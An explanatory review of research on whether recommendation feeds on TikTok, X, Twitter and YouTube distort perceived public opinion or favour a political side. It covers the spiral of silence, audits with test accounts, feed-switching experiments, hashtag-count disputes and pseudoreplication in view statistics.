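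Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a field experiment with mixed results on Bluesky, a social network that lets users install their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by engagement, one reduced the influence of the loudest accounts, and one was chronological. Users with the engagement feed were less accurate about the norms of their own network. They overestimated how much its members disliked the other political side, but underestimated its tolerance of toxic language, even though they saw more toxic posts. Brady suggests that they had also seen the arguments such posts provoke, and took these as a sign of disapproval.

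So a lopsided feed can mislead people about the views of those around them, but we can't always predict from its content which way it will mislead them. A pro-life user who sees pro-choice videos with furious replies underneath may well conclude that the public is divided. Both studies also measured beliefs about how people behave and feel online. An experiment could test the claim much more directly by varying the share of pro-choice videos in a feed and then asking participants to guess the share of pro-choice users.

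### The spiral of silence

A false impression of public opinion could change which opinions people express, and so appear to be true. In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the spiral of silence theory, which holds that people fear isolation and so watch for signs of which opinions are popular. Those who think they are in the minority speak up less, which makes their opinion look rarer and leads more people who share it to go quiet. If this happens on TikTok, with the recommender system providing those signs, a modest majority for one opinion could turn into a nearly unanimous feed.

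Matsumoto and colleagues say their survey results are consistent with a spiral of silence, but that the survey was not designed to test for one. They also suggest a related explanation, that creators may not bother to make videos that will reach only a small audience. This explanation fits the war data poorly, since pro-Israel videos had a larger share of the views than of the uploads.

The theory is difficult to test on social media because only the people who speak are visible (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021, *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*), so researchers have to ask people what they keep to themselves. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) did this in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* with members of twelve political communities on Reddit. They had a language model propose topics that would divide each community without breaking its rules, and asked active members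 to check them. They then asked members where they stood, whether they thought most of the community agreed, and whether they would post their opinion.

The 439 responses support the theory. Participants who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1% of the time and were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority. They were also less likely to upvote posts that expressed minority opinions. Recommender systems learn from likes as well as posts, so if people who privately agree with a video don't click "like", the system could underestimate its appeal. Participants were more willing to share a minority opinion in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderation was stricter, although Zhao and colleagues had expected moderation to help.

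Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside Reddit when they surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20 for *Silence and Noise*. Users were less likely to give their opinions if they felt less support from their audience or had a larger one. When they did speak, they often adjusted what they said towards the views of the group. In such cases, even a count of everything posted will make a community look more united than it is.

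Zhao and colleagues also compared what people post in Reddit's largest US politics community with what its members believe. They found that 74.4% of the news links shared there were liberal, compared with 58.6% of active members. The gap would arise if liberals shared about twice as many links per person as everyone else, which is close to the difference in posting that the survey found. However, the community only allows links from an approved list of news outlets, and that list may also be slanted.

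The same difference would not be enough to explain the imbalance on TikTok. If pro-choice users posted twice as many abortion videos per person as pro-life users, about 79% of the videos would be pro-choice. To reach 96.5%, they would have to post more than 14 times as many. Self-silencing may be much stronger on TikTok, where videos often show the creator's face and can spread to millions of strangers, but nobody has measured it there. Silence is more probably one of several causes, along with differences in age and in how strongly each side felt after the Court's decision.

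The theory explains the Israel-Palestine case less well. The two sides were about equally large, so pro-Israel users could have felt outnumbered only after seeing what others posted. But in the first week, pro-Israel videos had at least as many views as pro-Palestine ones, so fear of isolation would have had to silence a large share of pro-Israel users within days.

Evidence from other settings is also mixed. *Are Chinese Netizens Willing to Speak Out?*, a study of reactions to food-safety controversies, notes that earlier tests of the theory, including some on abortion, generally supported it, though the size of the effect varied. *Breaking the spiral of silence*, about a scandal in the Japanese entertainment industry, describes a study of Facebook comments in which people with discriminatory minority views did not hesitate to express them. It also cites a simulation in which silence spread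 less easily when people had small social networks. So a pro-life user whose contacts are mostly pro-life may not care what other TikTok users seem to think.

### Whether a slanted feed changes opinions

People sometimes cite a series of experiments on YouTube recommendations as evidence that slanted feeds do little harm. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited almost 9,000 Americans to use it. In the first three of their four experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, the recommendations were evenly split. The videos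 and the links between them came from YouTube. Participants spent 23 minutes on the site on average, and answered questions about their opinions a week before and immediately afterwards.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose a share of liberal videos that was 6 percentage points higher with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose a share of conservative videos that was 12 points higher. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but only two shifts were found, both in the third experiment. Conservatives shown slanted recommendations ended 0.03 more conservative than those shown balanced ones, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended 0.05 more conservative. In a fourth experiment, participants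 watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, and making the series increasingly extreme had no detectable effect.

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with people who claim that algorithms polarise their users, but they acknowledge that 23 minutes can't show what months of viewing would do. The larger problem for the question of a false majority is that they asked participants about their policy opinions, trust in the media and feelings towards the other party, but not about how many other people agreed with them. A pro-life user could watch pro-choice videos for a year without changing their mind and still come to believe that hardly anyone shares their view.

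The experiments also did not recreate the situation that pro-life and pro-Israel users described. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, and the slanted recommendations then gave them more videos from that side. This is a reasonable model of a filter bubble. Only moderates started with a video from a randomly chosen side, so the experiments don't show what happens when people with firm views see mostly videos from the other side.

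Short exposure can sometimes change what people believe. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that small changes to the selection and ranking of posts affected beliefs in an experiment with about 1,500 participants. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, one group voted on posts about six topics, including religion and forecasts about society. Then another 1,000 people stated their beliefs, saw a feed of three posts, and stated them again. Some feeds used random posts, others the posts with the most engagement, and others posts that the participant's own political side had approved. People may be easier to sway about a forecast than about gun control, an issue many Americans made up their minds about long ago.

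One of Liu and colleagues' results suggests that a dominant stance could also strengthen its position by putting off people who disagree with it. In their gun-control experiment, moderates who started with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less on the site if their recommendations were slanted than if they were balanced. In one of the minimum-wage experiments, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer if their recommendations were slanted. The researchers think these "moderates" were really somewhat liberal, which would mean that people left when the site kept offering them the other side. If pro-Israel users on TikTok do the same, they will scroll past videos about the war, and the system will learn mainly from the pro-Palestine users who keep watching. In the TikTok survey, pro-Israel respondents were more likely than pro-Palestine ones to say they had seen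 little or nothing about the war, though some of them may never have been interested in it.

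## The view that feeds favour one political side whatever users think

The views so far attribute a feed's slant to the individual user or to the group that dominates a platform. Other researchers suspect that some feeds favour one political side for all users. On this view, liberals and conservatives may both get feeds that suit them, but one side's feed suits it better, even in places where that side usually loses elections.

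A single audit can't easily distinguish a feed that favours one political side whatever users think from one that magnifies the majority's stance, because in both cases one side sees more content it agrees with. Where the other side is in the majority, however, a feed that magnifies the majority's stance should favour that side instead, while a feed with a fixed political lean should still favour the same side as before. A platform's owner could order such a lean, but it could also arise unintentionally if a ranking rule rewarded angry videos and one party's supporters made more of them.

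### TikTok in three American states

On TikTok, the main test of this view is the audit that Ibrahim and colleagues ran during the 2024 presidential campaign and published in *Nature* in May 2026. Each week from 30 April to 4 November, they set up 21 new accounts on separate phones, with stated ages of 22 to 24. They faked the phones' locations to place six accounts in New York (a Democratic state), six in Texas (a Republican one) and nine in Georgia (a swing state). Half of the New York and Texas accounts were Democratic and half Republican. Georgia had three of each, plus three neutral ones.

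Partisan accounts first watched one minute each of up to 400 videos from channels that supported their party. To keep this first stage fair, the researchers paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes. After a one-day pause, the partisan accounts moved to the For You page, where they watched ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. Neutral accounts went straight to the For You page.

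Many runs failed because TikTok suspended the account or the phone lost its connection. Of 567 attempts, 323 met the researchers' standard of at least 150 recommended videos. They had originally planned to require 500.

The successful accounts saw 284,093 recommended videos, of which 176,252 were distinct. The results rest on the 22.8% of distinct videos that had English transcripts. Three language models classified each transcript by vote as political or not and, if political, as for or against either party or neutral. To check whether the missing transcripts mattered, students watched and labelled samples of the other videos. Fewer of these were political, but the mix of parties among the political ones was about the same. The missing transcripts are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although a transcript can't capture a mocking caption or edit.

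Republican accounts saw 11.5% more videos that favoured their own party than Democratic accounts did, according to the article's abstract, or 11.8% more according to its results section. Democratic accounts saw 7.5% more videos that favoured the other party. The preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), gives this second figure as 7.5% in its abstract and 8.0% in its introduction.

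The article doesn't say whether these are relative differences or percentage points, but its other figures only make sense if they are points. Of the political videos that Democratic accounts saw, 17.1% favoured the Republicans, while 8.1% of those that Republican accounts saw favoured the Democrats. The first share is more than twice the second, which doesn't fit a relative difference of 7.5%. The difference in points is 9.0, which is much closer to 7.5.

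### What the three states test

Supplementary figures released with an early version of the study show what the accounts saw in each state, as a share of their political videos:

| State | Democratic accounts: own side | Democratic accounts: other side | Republican accounts: own side | Republican accounts: other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 37.0% | 16.4% | 51.6% | 9.1% |
| Georgia | 39.7% | 17.3% | 58.7% | 7.7% |
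| Texas | 34.2% | 18.4% | 57.4% | 7.7% |

The gaps in own-side content here are larger than the headline 11.8 points, probably because these figures count every video equally, while the headline figure averages over accounts.

On TikTok, Republican accounts saw more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did in all three states, even in New York, where Democratic views are more popular. The local majority therefore can't explain the direction of the lean. It may have had some effect on the size, since the gap in own-side content was 15 points in New York and 23 in Texas.

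The test is weaker than it looks because we don't know how much the system used the phones' locations. A feed that followed the opinions of a national audience would also have leaned the same way in all three places. The comparison therefore rules out a feed that followed the local majority, but not one that followed a national majority.

The results also don't fit the strongest form of the view, in which the feed pushes everyone towards one party. Democratic accounts in every state saw about twice as many videos favouring their own side as the other. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish between "partisan bias", where all accounts move towards one party, and "asymmetric polarization", where both sides get more of their own content but one side gets a larger increase. The results for their partisan accounts look more like asymmetric polarization. As the election approached, both groups' feeds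 became more one-sided, although the seeding channels had hardly changed.

The neutral accounts are a better test of whether the feed leans the same way for everybody. In Georgia, 24% of the political videos shown to them favoured Republicans and 7% favoured Democrats. But political videos made up less than 4% of the transcribed videos in these feeds, and the 17-point gap falls to about 5 points if we average over accounts instead of pooling the videos. The few political videos shown to uninterested users in this one swing state seem to have leaned mildly Republican.

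### A lean made of attacks

Almost all of the asymmetry (8.4 of 9.0 percentage points) came from videos attacking the account's own party. These made up 14.2% of the political videos in Democratic accounts' feeds and 5.8% in Republican accounts' feeds. Videos supporting the opposing party were about equally rare for both groups, at 2.9% of political videos for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican accounts.

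In Georgia, Democratic and Republican accounts had nearly the same share of political videos praising their own party (16.8% and 16.7%), but videos attacking the other party made up 22.9% for Democratic accounts and 42.0% for Republican ones.

So it would be more accurate to say that TikTok's feed promoted attacks on the Democrats than that it promoted the Republicans. The researchers counted every anti-Democratic video as favouring the Republicans. Of the 1,949 anti-Democratic videos in their data, 239 dealt with Israel and Gaza and 288 with Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. A left-wing creator who condemned Biden's support for Israel, or a worried Democrat who wanted him to step aside, could easily have made some of these. The system may then have correctly predicted that Democratic users would watch them. Nobody has counted how many of the attacks came from the left. The Democrats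 also held the White House, so some of the hostility may have been aimed at whoever was in power.

Other research suggests why attacks might do well in a ranked feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side, and the political tweets among them expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. A system like this would favour whichever side produced more, or more compelling, attacks, even without a built-in preference for either party.

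It's less clear that this happened on TikTok. Attack videos there had more total views and likes than supportive ones, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that the two kinds got similar engagement per view, and supportive videos got more comments per view. The attack videos' larger totals could therefore be a result of TikTok recommending them more.

### Whether popularity explains the lean

To test whether Republican videos were simply more popular, the researchers simulated feeds that depended only on public measures of popularity. For each week, they took the videos their accounts had been shown so far and drew a random sample in which, for example, a video with twice as many likes was twice as likely to appear. They then subtracted the Democratic share of the sample from the Republican share and repeated the draw 100 times. Other versions used comments, shares, views, followers or combinations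 of these, and some gave newer videos an advantage.

The real feeds had a skew of about 0.2 towards the Republicans. None of the simulations came close to this, and many leaned Democratic. The article gives the number of models as 48 in one place and 39 in another. On the combined measure that most favoured Republican videos, their advantage would have had to be 9.4 times as large to produce the observed skew. The preprint used the gap in likes instead, which would have had to be 98 times as large.

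The researchers checked whether Democrats are simply more willing than Republicans to watch the other side's videos, and found no sign of this in the comments. About 13% of the sampled comments on Democratic videos took the Republican side, while 8.5% of those on Republican videos took the Democratic side. The difference could be chance, but if anything Republicans were more inclined to comment on their opponents' videos.

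These tests make it unlikely that likes and shares explain the lean, but they leave out watch time, which is probably the most important measure. TikTok ranks videos partly by how long it expects people to watch them, and it doesn't publish watch times. The simulations also sampled only from videos that the system had already shown these accounts, so they can't be used to measure what creators had uploaded. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the mix of videos uploaded could be part of the explanation.

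The choice of seed channels is another possible cause. Although the channels were equally popular, eight of the twelve Democratic ones belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often run by independent creators. TikTok may treat someone who watches a senator's clips as a general follower of the news, and such people see criticism of both parties, while it may treat someone who watches independent commentators as a committed fan. The Republican channels also made somewhat more attack videos, but the researchers found that this didn't predict how many attacks an account later saw.

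As a further check, the researchers surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about changes in their feeds. Republicans reported a larger shift towards Republican content than Democrats did towards Democratic content. The researchers interpret this as a sign that real users noticed the lean. But the question covered the year from March 2024, which included Donald Trump's election victory. Any feed that followed the news would have shown more of him, and the survey can't separate that effect from a change in the ranking.

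In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, an informal account of the project, the team says it can't tell whether the result came from deliberate design or from the system's response to the available content. The accounts were also only a week old, so months of use might have widened or closed the gap.

### X's feed

Evidence from X is in some ways stronger, because researchers there have been able to experiment on real users. An audit with artificial accounts points in the same direction. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran 120 accounts for six weeks around the 2024 election and compared those that had a political leaning with new ones that had none. Left- and right-leaning accounts both saw more from their own side, as the filter-bubble view predicts. But the new accounts' default feeds leaned right, and a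 user's stance could not have caused this because these accounts had not expressed one.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested how X's ranked feed affects its users. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, when 76% of them used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of those who started, 4,965 completed the final survey.

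This created two experiments. In one, some people who had used the chronological feed switched the algorithm on and others kept the chronological feed. In the other, some people who had used the ranked feed switched the algorithm off. The table gives the effect of switching in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
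| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column, and none in the second, were statistically significant. When people switched the algorithm on, a combined index of their policy views and opinions on the news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalty and feelings towards the other party didn't change. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, with Democrats largely unmoved, but the sample was too small for a firm comparison between groups.

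The researchers asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed had a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% versus 14.6%) and almost the same share of liberal posts (33.0% versus 32.0%). It therefore "promotes conservative content" only in comparison with the same users' chronological feeds, and it still showed about two liberal posts for every conservative one.

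The conservative share of political posts rose for both groups, from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. A system that only matched each user's stance would have lowered the share for Democrats. Of the results in this area, this is the clearest sign of a lean that doesn't depend on the user's views, though the shift is only a few percentage points.

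Part of the feed's conservative tilt may come from how X treats news organisations. Their posts made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the ranked one, and more of the lost posts came from liberal outlets than from conservative ones. Activists on both the left and the right had a larger share of the ranked feed. If X demotes news outlets for a non-political reason, such as the links in their posts, the feed would still become more conservative.

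People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think switching it off didn't reverse its effects because people still follow the accounts it led them to and see their posts. This could also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which only switched the ranking off, found no effect on political attitudes.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to the algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't change the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality. The evidence on switching the algorithm on also comes from only 1,206 people. Still, the experiment ran for seven weeks on a real platform, which is much more realistic than the 23 minutes participants spent on Liu and colleagues' imitation of YouTube. That may be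 why it found a clearer effect on opinion.

The experiment covers X in the summer of 2023, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. In *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bonk (2026) reports a newer finding that suggests the two sides still have different experiences there.

### Germany's 2025 election

Germany has several large parties, so a test there can show whether a feed favours a particular party. Concern has centred on the AfD, a far-right party that won about a fifth of the vote in the February 2025 federal election.

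Shortly before that election, the campaign group Global Witness set up test accounts that followed the four largest parties equally. Of the political posts that the platforms then recommended from other accounts, 78% on TikTok and 64% on X supported the AfD. Those shares are far higher than the party's fifth of the vote, but they came from very few accounts. TikTok said that the group's election tests used between three and nine accounts each, and that this "flawed methodology" didn't reflect how its recommendations work, as reported in Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025).

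TikTok has an obvious stake in the matter, but its objection is a good one. Baumann and colleagues' accounts with two interests all followed the same rules, yet one interest nearly disappeared from some of their feeds. The feed of an account that follows four parties could tip towards one of them in the same way. With three accounts, we can't tell such an accident from a real lean. The objection is much weaker against an audit with 323 accounts.

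Jasper Tjaden and colleagues also studied TikTok around German elections and found that the AfD had an unusually large reach among young users. Ibrahim and colleagues report in their preprint that Tjaden's team assigned a video to a party if its description contained a hashtag linked to that party. They warn that this method wouldn't work in the United States, where "#trump" is among the hashtags that Democratic channels use most. If German critics of the AfD also tag it, some of the party's apparent reach comes from its opponents' videos.

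Another study helps explain how a party could get such a reach without favouritism. Solovev and colleagues analysed about 25,000 TikTok videos that German politicians posted before the 2025 election. Videos that expressed anger or attacked other groups drew more engagement than positive ones. Parties at both ends of the political spectrum posted more of these negative videos than centrist parties did, and were better at getting a response. A ranking that rewards engagement would therefore help the far left as well as the far right. But Solovev and colleagues measured responses to videos, not what appeared in anyone's feed.

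The viewing histories that Wedel and colleagues collected around the same election showed no clear push towards extreme content. But most of the donors were left-wing voters, so their feeds are weak evidence of what an undecided voter would have seen.

### Leans that differ between platforms

The idea that ranked feeds favour the right is older than the recent disputes about TikTok and X. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological one. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues (2022) used this group, which included nearly two million daily users, to measure how much ranking increased the reach of politicians' tweets. Ranking increased the mainstream right's reach more than the mainstream left's in six of the seven countries they studied, all except Germany. It raised reach by 167% for the Conservatives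 and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in Britain.

This is good evidence that the ranking itself favours one side. Because Twitter assigned users at random, both groups had the same mix of opinions and the same tweets to draw on, so neither the audience nor the supply of tweets can explain the difference. Hostility to whoever is in power can't explain it either, because the Conservatives governed Britain at the time and were in opposition in Canada. The researchers didn't identify the cause, and they found no sign that ranking helped the far left or far right more than moderates.

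*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* examined what volunteers saw from the accounts they followed. For 51 far-left participants, ranking increased the visibility of far-left accounts by about 22%. It seemed to reduce the visibility of right-leaning accounts by 11%, though the margin of error included zero. Ranking can lean right overall and still be personalised, and for these users personalisation apparently outweighed that lean.

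*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes a Twitter experiment with bots that behaved identically except for the first account each one followed. Those that started with a right-leaning source stayed on the right, while those that started on the left drifted towards the centre and saw more conservative content. The drift came mainly from the accounts the bots encountered and followed, and the researchers found no strong or consistent bias in Twitter's ranking of the news feed. A neutral ranking can therefore look biased, because otherwise identical newcomers can end up with unequal feeds if the users around each side differ in how partisan they are.

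On YouTube, the lean may have gone the other way. The team that found a Republican lean on TikTok had earlier built YouTube accounts for six types of user, from far left to far right, and collected over 120,000 recommended videos. Besides the left lean described above, they reported in 2023 that YouTube pulled users away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right. Because the same researchers found opposite leans using broadly similar methods, it's hard to attribute their TikTok result to their own politics or to a method that always makes the right look favoured.

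But the YouTube audit by Haroon and colleagues, from the same year, suggested the opposite. Right-leaning profiles got more videos from their own side the further they followed the recommendations. The two audits may disagree because they tested the system at different times, chose different test videos, or sorted channels into left and right differently. Until someone explains the disagreement, we can't say which way YouTube leaned, and single audits of other platforms deserve some of the same doubt.

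If the left lean on YouTube was real, predicting engagement doesn't by itself favour the right. The direction of the lean would have to depend on something that varies between platforms, such as who makes the videos or which responses the ranking rewards. Musk's ownership, a popular explanation for the lean on X, can't fully explain it, because Twitter's ranking favoured the right in most countries years before he bought the company. His purchase may have changed the size of the lean, but we can't tell by comparing the two sets of results, because Huszár and colleagues measured the reach of politicians' tweets and Gauthier and colleagues measured the mix of posts in users' feeds.

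## The view that the apparent favouring comes from supply, audiences and faulty statistics

Some researchers think most apparent favouring has little to do with ranking. If one side posts twenty times as many videos as the other, its videos will dominate under almost any ranking rule. If its supporters are more numerous or keener, those videos will also collect more views and likes. An analyst who uses the wrong statistical test can also find a highly significant difference between two sides that the platform treats alike. Supply could account for much of what Matsumoto and colleagues measured on abortion, since pro-choice videos made up about the same share of uploads as of views.

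### The dispute over hashtag totals

In the weeks after Hamas's attack in October 2023, critics accused TikTok of pushing pro-Palestinian videos, and both the critics and the company cited hashtag counts. Axios' *On TikTok, views of pro-Palestine posts far surpass views of pro-Israel posts* (2023) reported that #StandwithPalestine had received nearly four times as many views worldwide as #StandwithIsrael over two weeks. Ynetnews' *TikTok denies pushing pro-Palestine content* reported that TikTok had counted more views for the Israeli hashtag in the United States, with 46 million between 7 and 31 October compared with 29 million for the Palestinian one.

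The two counts differ mainly in who was watching. Semafor's *Asian and Middle Eastern users tilt TikTok balance toward Palestinians* found that users in the Middle East and Southeast Asia drove the global gap, while American viewing was roughly even. Semafor's *TikTok tells advertisers Israel is trending but not Palestine* pointed out that TikTok is also blocked in India, where opinion is largely pro-Israel.

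TikTok's November statement called blunt comparisons of hashtags "severely flawed", but it also compared hashtags on other platforms. Instagram had 5.7 million posts tagged #FreePalestine and 214,000 tagged #standwithIsrael, a ratio of 27 to 1. On Facebook the ratio was 40 to 1. If platforms with different owners and different ranking systems have the same imbalance, TikTok's ranking is probably not the main cause. But these ratios compare an old slogan with a new one. By TikTok's account, nine in ten American videos tagged #standwithIsrael were less than a month old.

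A month later, critics used this method against the company. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) compared the number of posts on Instagram and TikTok for 60 hashtags. The institute, which studies online threats, expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for each TikTok post because Instagram had more users.

| Subject of the hashtags | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
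|---|---|
| Pop culture | about 2 |
| Pro-Palestine | 1.3 |
| Pro-Israel | 6.2 |
| Pro-Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |

The institute concluded that there was a "strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or suppresses content according to the Chinese government's interests.

Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the totals covered each platform's entire history. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had years of posts about Tibet from before TikTok existed. Instagram's users are also older, and more of them remember the Tibetan protests of 2008. Matzko added that none of this proved TikTok innocent. His argument is weaker for Ukraine, because most of those hashtags refer to a war that became a full-scale invasion only in 2022, when both platforms were well established.

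Critics also used placebo hashtags, according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026). A placebo hashtag is one that nobody has a motive to suppress. If its ratio is just as lopsided, the method can't distinguish suppression from ordinary differences between the platforms. The institute's pop-culture hashtags, such as those for Taylor Swift and the Barbie film, were a poor version of this check. A fair placebo for Tibet would be a subject that interested people of the same age in the same years.

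The data may also be unreliable. TikTok's advertising portal showed over 225 million posts for #standwithkashmir, roughly ten times as many as for all the other political hashtags in the sample combined. The institute thought this could hardly have happened without TikTok's knowledge, but a faulty counter seems at least as likely.

In a comment under Schneier's *TikTok Editorial Analysis* (2024), J. Nathan Matias, who studies platform algorithms, rejected both sides' use of hashtags. He wrote that TikTok's use of an unreliable method did not justify repeating it, and that nobody can infer algorithmic bias from post counts. The Daily Herald reported that TikTok then restricted the search tool that the Network Contagion Research Institute had used to the top 100 hashtags in each industry, saying that people had "misused" it. The institute complained in a later report that this made its findings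 "irreplicable", and it switched to test accounts.

### More posts, or more views per post

A more informative comparison separates how much each side posts from how many views each post gets. In *Getting to know the TikTok Research API*, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who also worked on the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, made this comparison for American posts about the war. She used hashtags to sort posts from twelve short periods between October 2023 and January 2024. She and Elizabeth Radway repeated the analysis for Cybersecurity for Democracy with posts from September 2025, using a somewhat different list of hashtags.

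| | 2023–24 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Palestine posts per pro-Israel post | 19 | 17 |
| Mean views, pro-Palestine | 1,386 | about 11,500 |
| Mean views, pro-Israel | 1,584 | about 2,400 |
| Median views, pro-Palestine | not reported | 472 |
| Median views, pro-Israel | not reported | 565 |

In the first period, pro-Palestine posts had 17 times as many total views as pro-Israel posts, but only because there were so many more of them. The average pro-Israel post got slightly more views than the average pro-Palestine post. Posts with only general hashtags such as #gaza were mostly news and had the highest average, at 4,833 views. Edelson noted that she would not expect this pattern if TikTok simply amplified the dominant side.

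The 2025 figures are harder to interpret because the mean and median give different results. Pro-Palestine videos had a mean view count nearly five times that of pro-Israel videos, but their median, the view count of the middle video when ranked by views, was slightly lower. Radway and Edelson found that a few extremely popular videos had raised the pro-Palestine mean, which can happen without affecting the median. JNS's *TikTok amplified pro Hamas content during Israel Gaza war* mentioned the medians but based its headline on the means.

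Both figures are useful. The median describes a typical creator's experience, and it shows no sign that TikTok held pro-Israel videos back. But viewers mostly see the hits. There were 17 times as many pro-Palestine posts, with nearly five times as many views per post, so they had about 80 times as many views in total. TikTok's ranking may have helped to produce the hits, but they may also have appealed to a larger audience. Radway and Edelson point to polls in which Americans under 50, in both parties, either mostly viewed Israel negatively or were close to evenly split.

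The labels add further uncertainty. Of the top twenty videos labelled pro-Israel, only eight expressed support for Israel, directly or indirectly, and two came from Jewish anti-Zionists. Many others were about antisemitism. Part of the gap in views may therefore come from comparing videos on two different subjects.

The choice of software can change what researchers find. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) sent the same searches to TikTok's research interface and to Apify, a commercial tool that copies what the website displays. The two sets of videos for a given hashtag or keyword had no overlap, though two samples from a huge pool will rarely coincide. More importantly, Apify's videos had far more views and likes and went back years, while the research interface sometimes returned only the last few minutes of a popular hashtag. A researcher who measured supply with one tool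 and popularity with the other could create an artificial gap between the two.

### Half a million readings from 67 accounts

Creators who suspect that TikTok is hiding their posts usually rely on view counts too. They call this shadow banning, when a platform reduces a user's visibility without notice. In an American survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, a drop in likes or views was the most common reason people gave for believing they had been shadow banned. Outsiders had even less evidence after TikTok's American app changed owners in January 2026.

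Ibrahim and Girmay collected their data about three months after that takeover, from 3 to 28 April. They chose 67 accounts with known positions on immigration enforcement, Donald Trump or Israel and Palestine, ranging from about 2,500 followers to 22 million. Every hour, they recorded the public counts of views, likes, comments, shares and saves for the accounts' recent videos, for a total of 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos. They have no readings from before the takeover, so the study can't show whether the new owner changed anything.

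They measured reach as views per 1,000 followers and compared the two sides using Cliff's δ. This is the chance that a random item from one side has more reach than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it has less. It runs from −1 to +1, and a δ of 0.4 means that the first side's item has more reach in 70% of such pairings if there are no ties. Positive values mean that the pro-Trump or pro-Israel side had more reach. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if stance had no effect on reach.

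| Counted as one observation | Trump | Israel/Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| An hourly reading | p too small for the software to represent | p = 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| A video | δ = 0.40, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | δ = 0.24, p = 0.0004 |
| An account | δ = 0.08, p = 0.71 | δ = 0.06, p = 0.81 |

So the same data can either seem to prove that TikTok suppresses anti-Trump and pro-Palestine content or provide no evidence that it does. The immigration accounts posted too few relevant videos to support a conclusion.

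### How repeated readings create a result

The tiny p-values come largely from pseudoreplication, which here means treating hourly readings as independent when they are not. In an invented example, two accounts support closing city centres to cars and two oppose it. The supporters' accounts get 60 and 40 views per 1,000 followers and the opponents' get 50 and 30, so the supporters' average is 10 higher. There are six ways to divide the four accounts into two labelled pairs, and four of them give a difference of at least 10 in one direction or the other. The p-value is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, so the difference is not good evidence that the algorithm favours the supporters.

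Now suppose we read each account's figure 100 times and it never changes. We have 200 readings per side, and the difference is still 10. A standard test that treats the readings as independent puts the standard error at about 1, so the difference is ten standard errors and p falls to around 10⁻²³. The result now looks beyond doubt, even though the repeated readings added no information about the accounts.

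Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, which is how many times larger the sample appears than it really is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of readings per video, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation that lies between videos rather than between readings of the same video. Ibrahim and Girmay had 173,050 readings of 940 relevant videos, or about 184 each, and the ICC was 0.98. This gives a design effect of about 180, so the readings contain about as much information as 960 independent ones. Even 960 is too high, because videos from the same account also resemble each other. The reach comparison used 31 accounts for Trump and 25 for Israel and Palestine.

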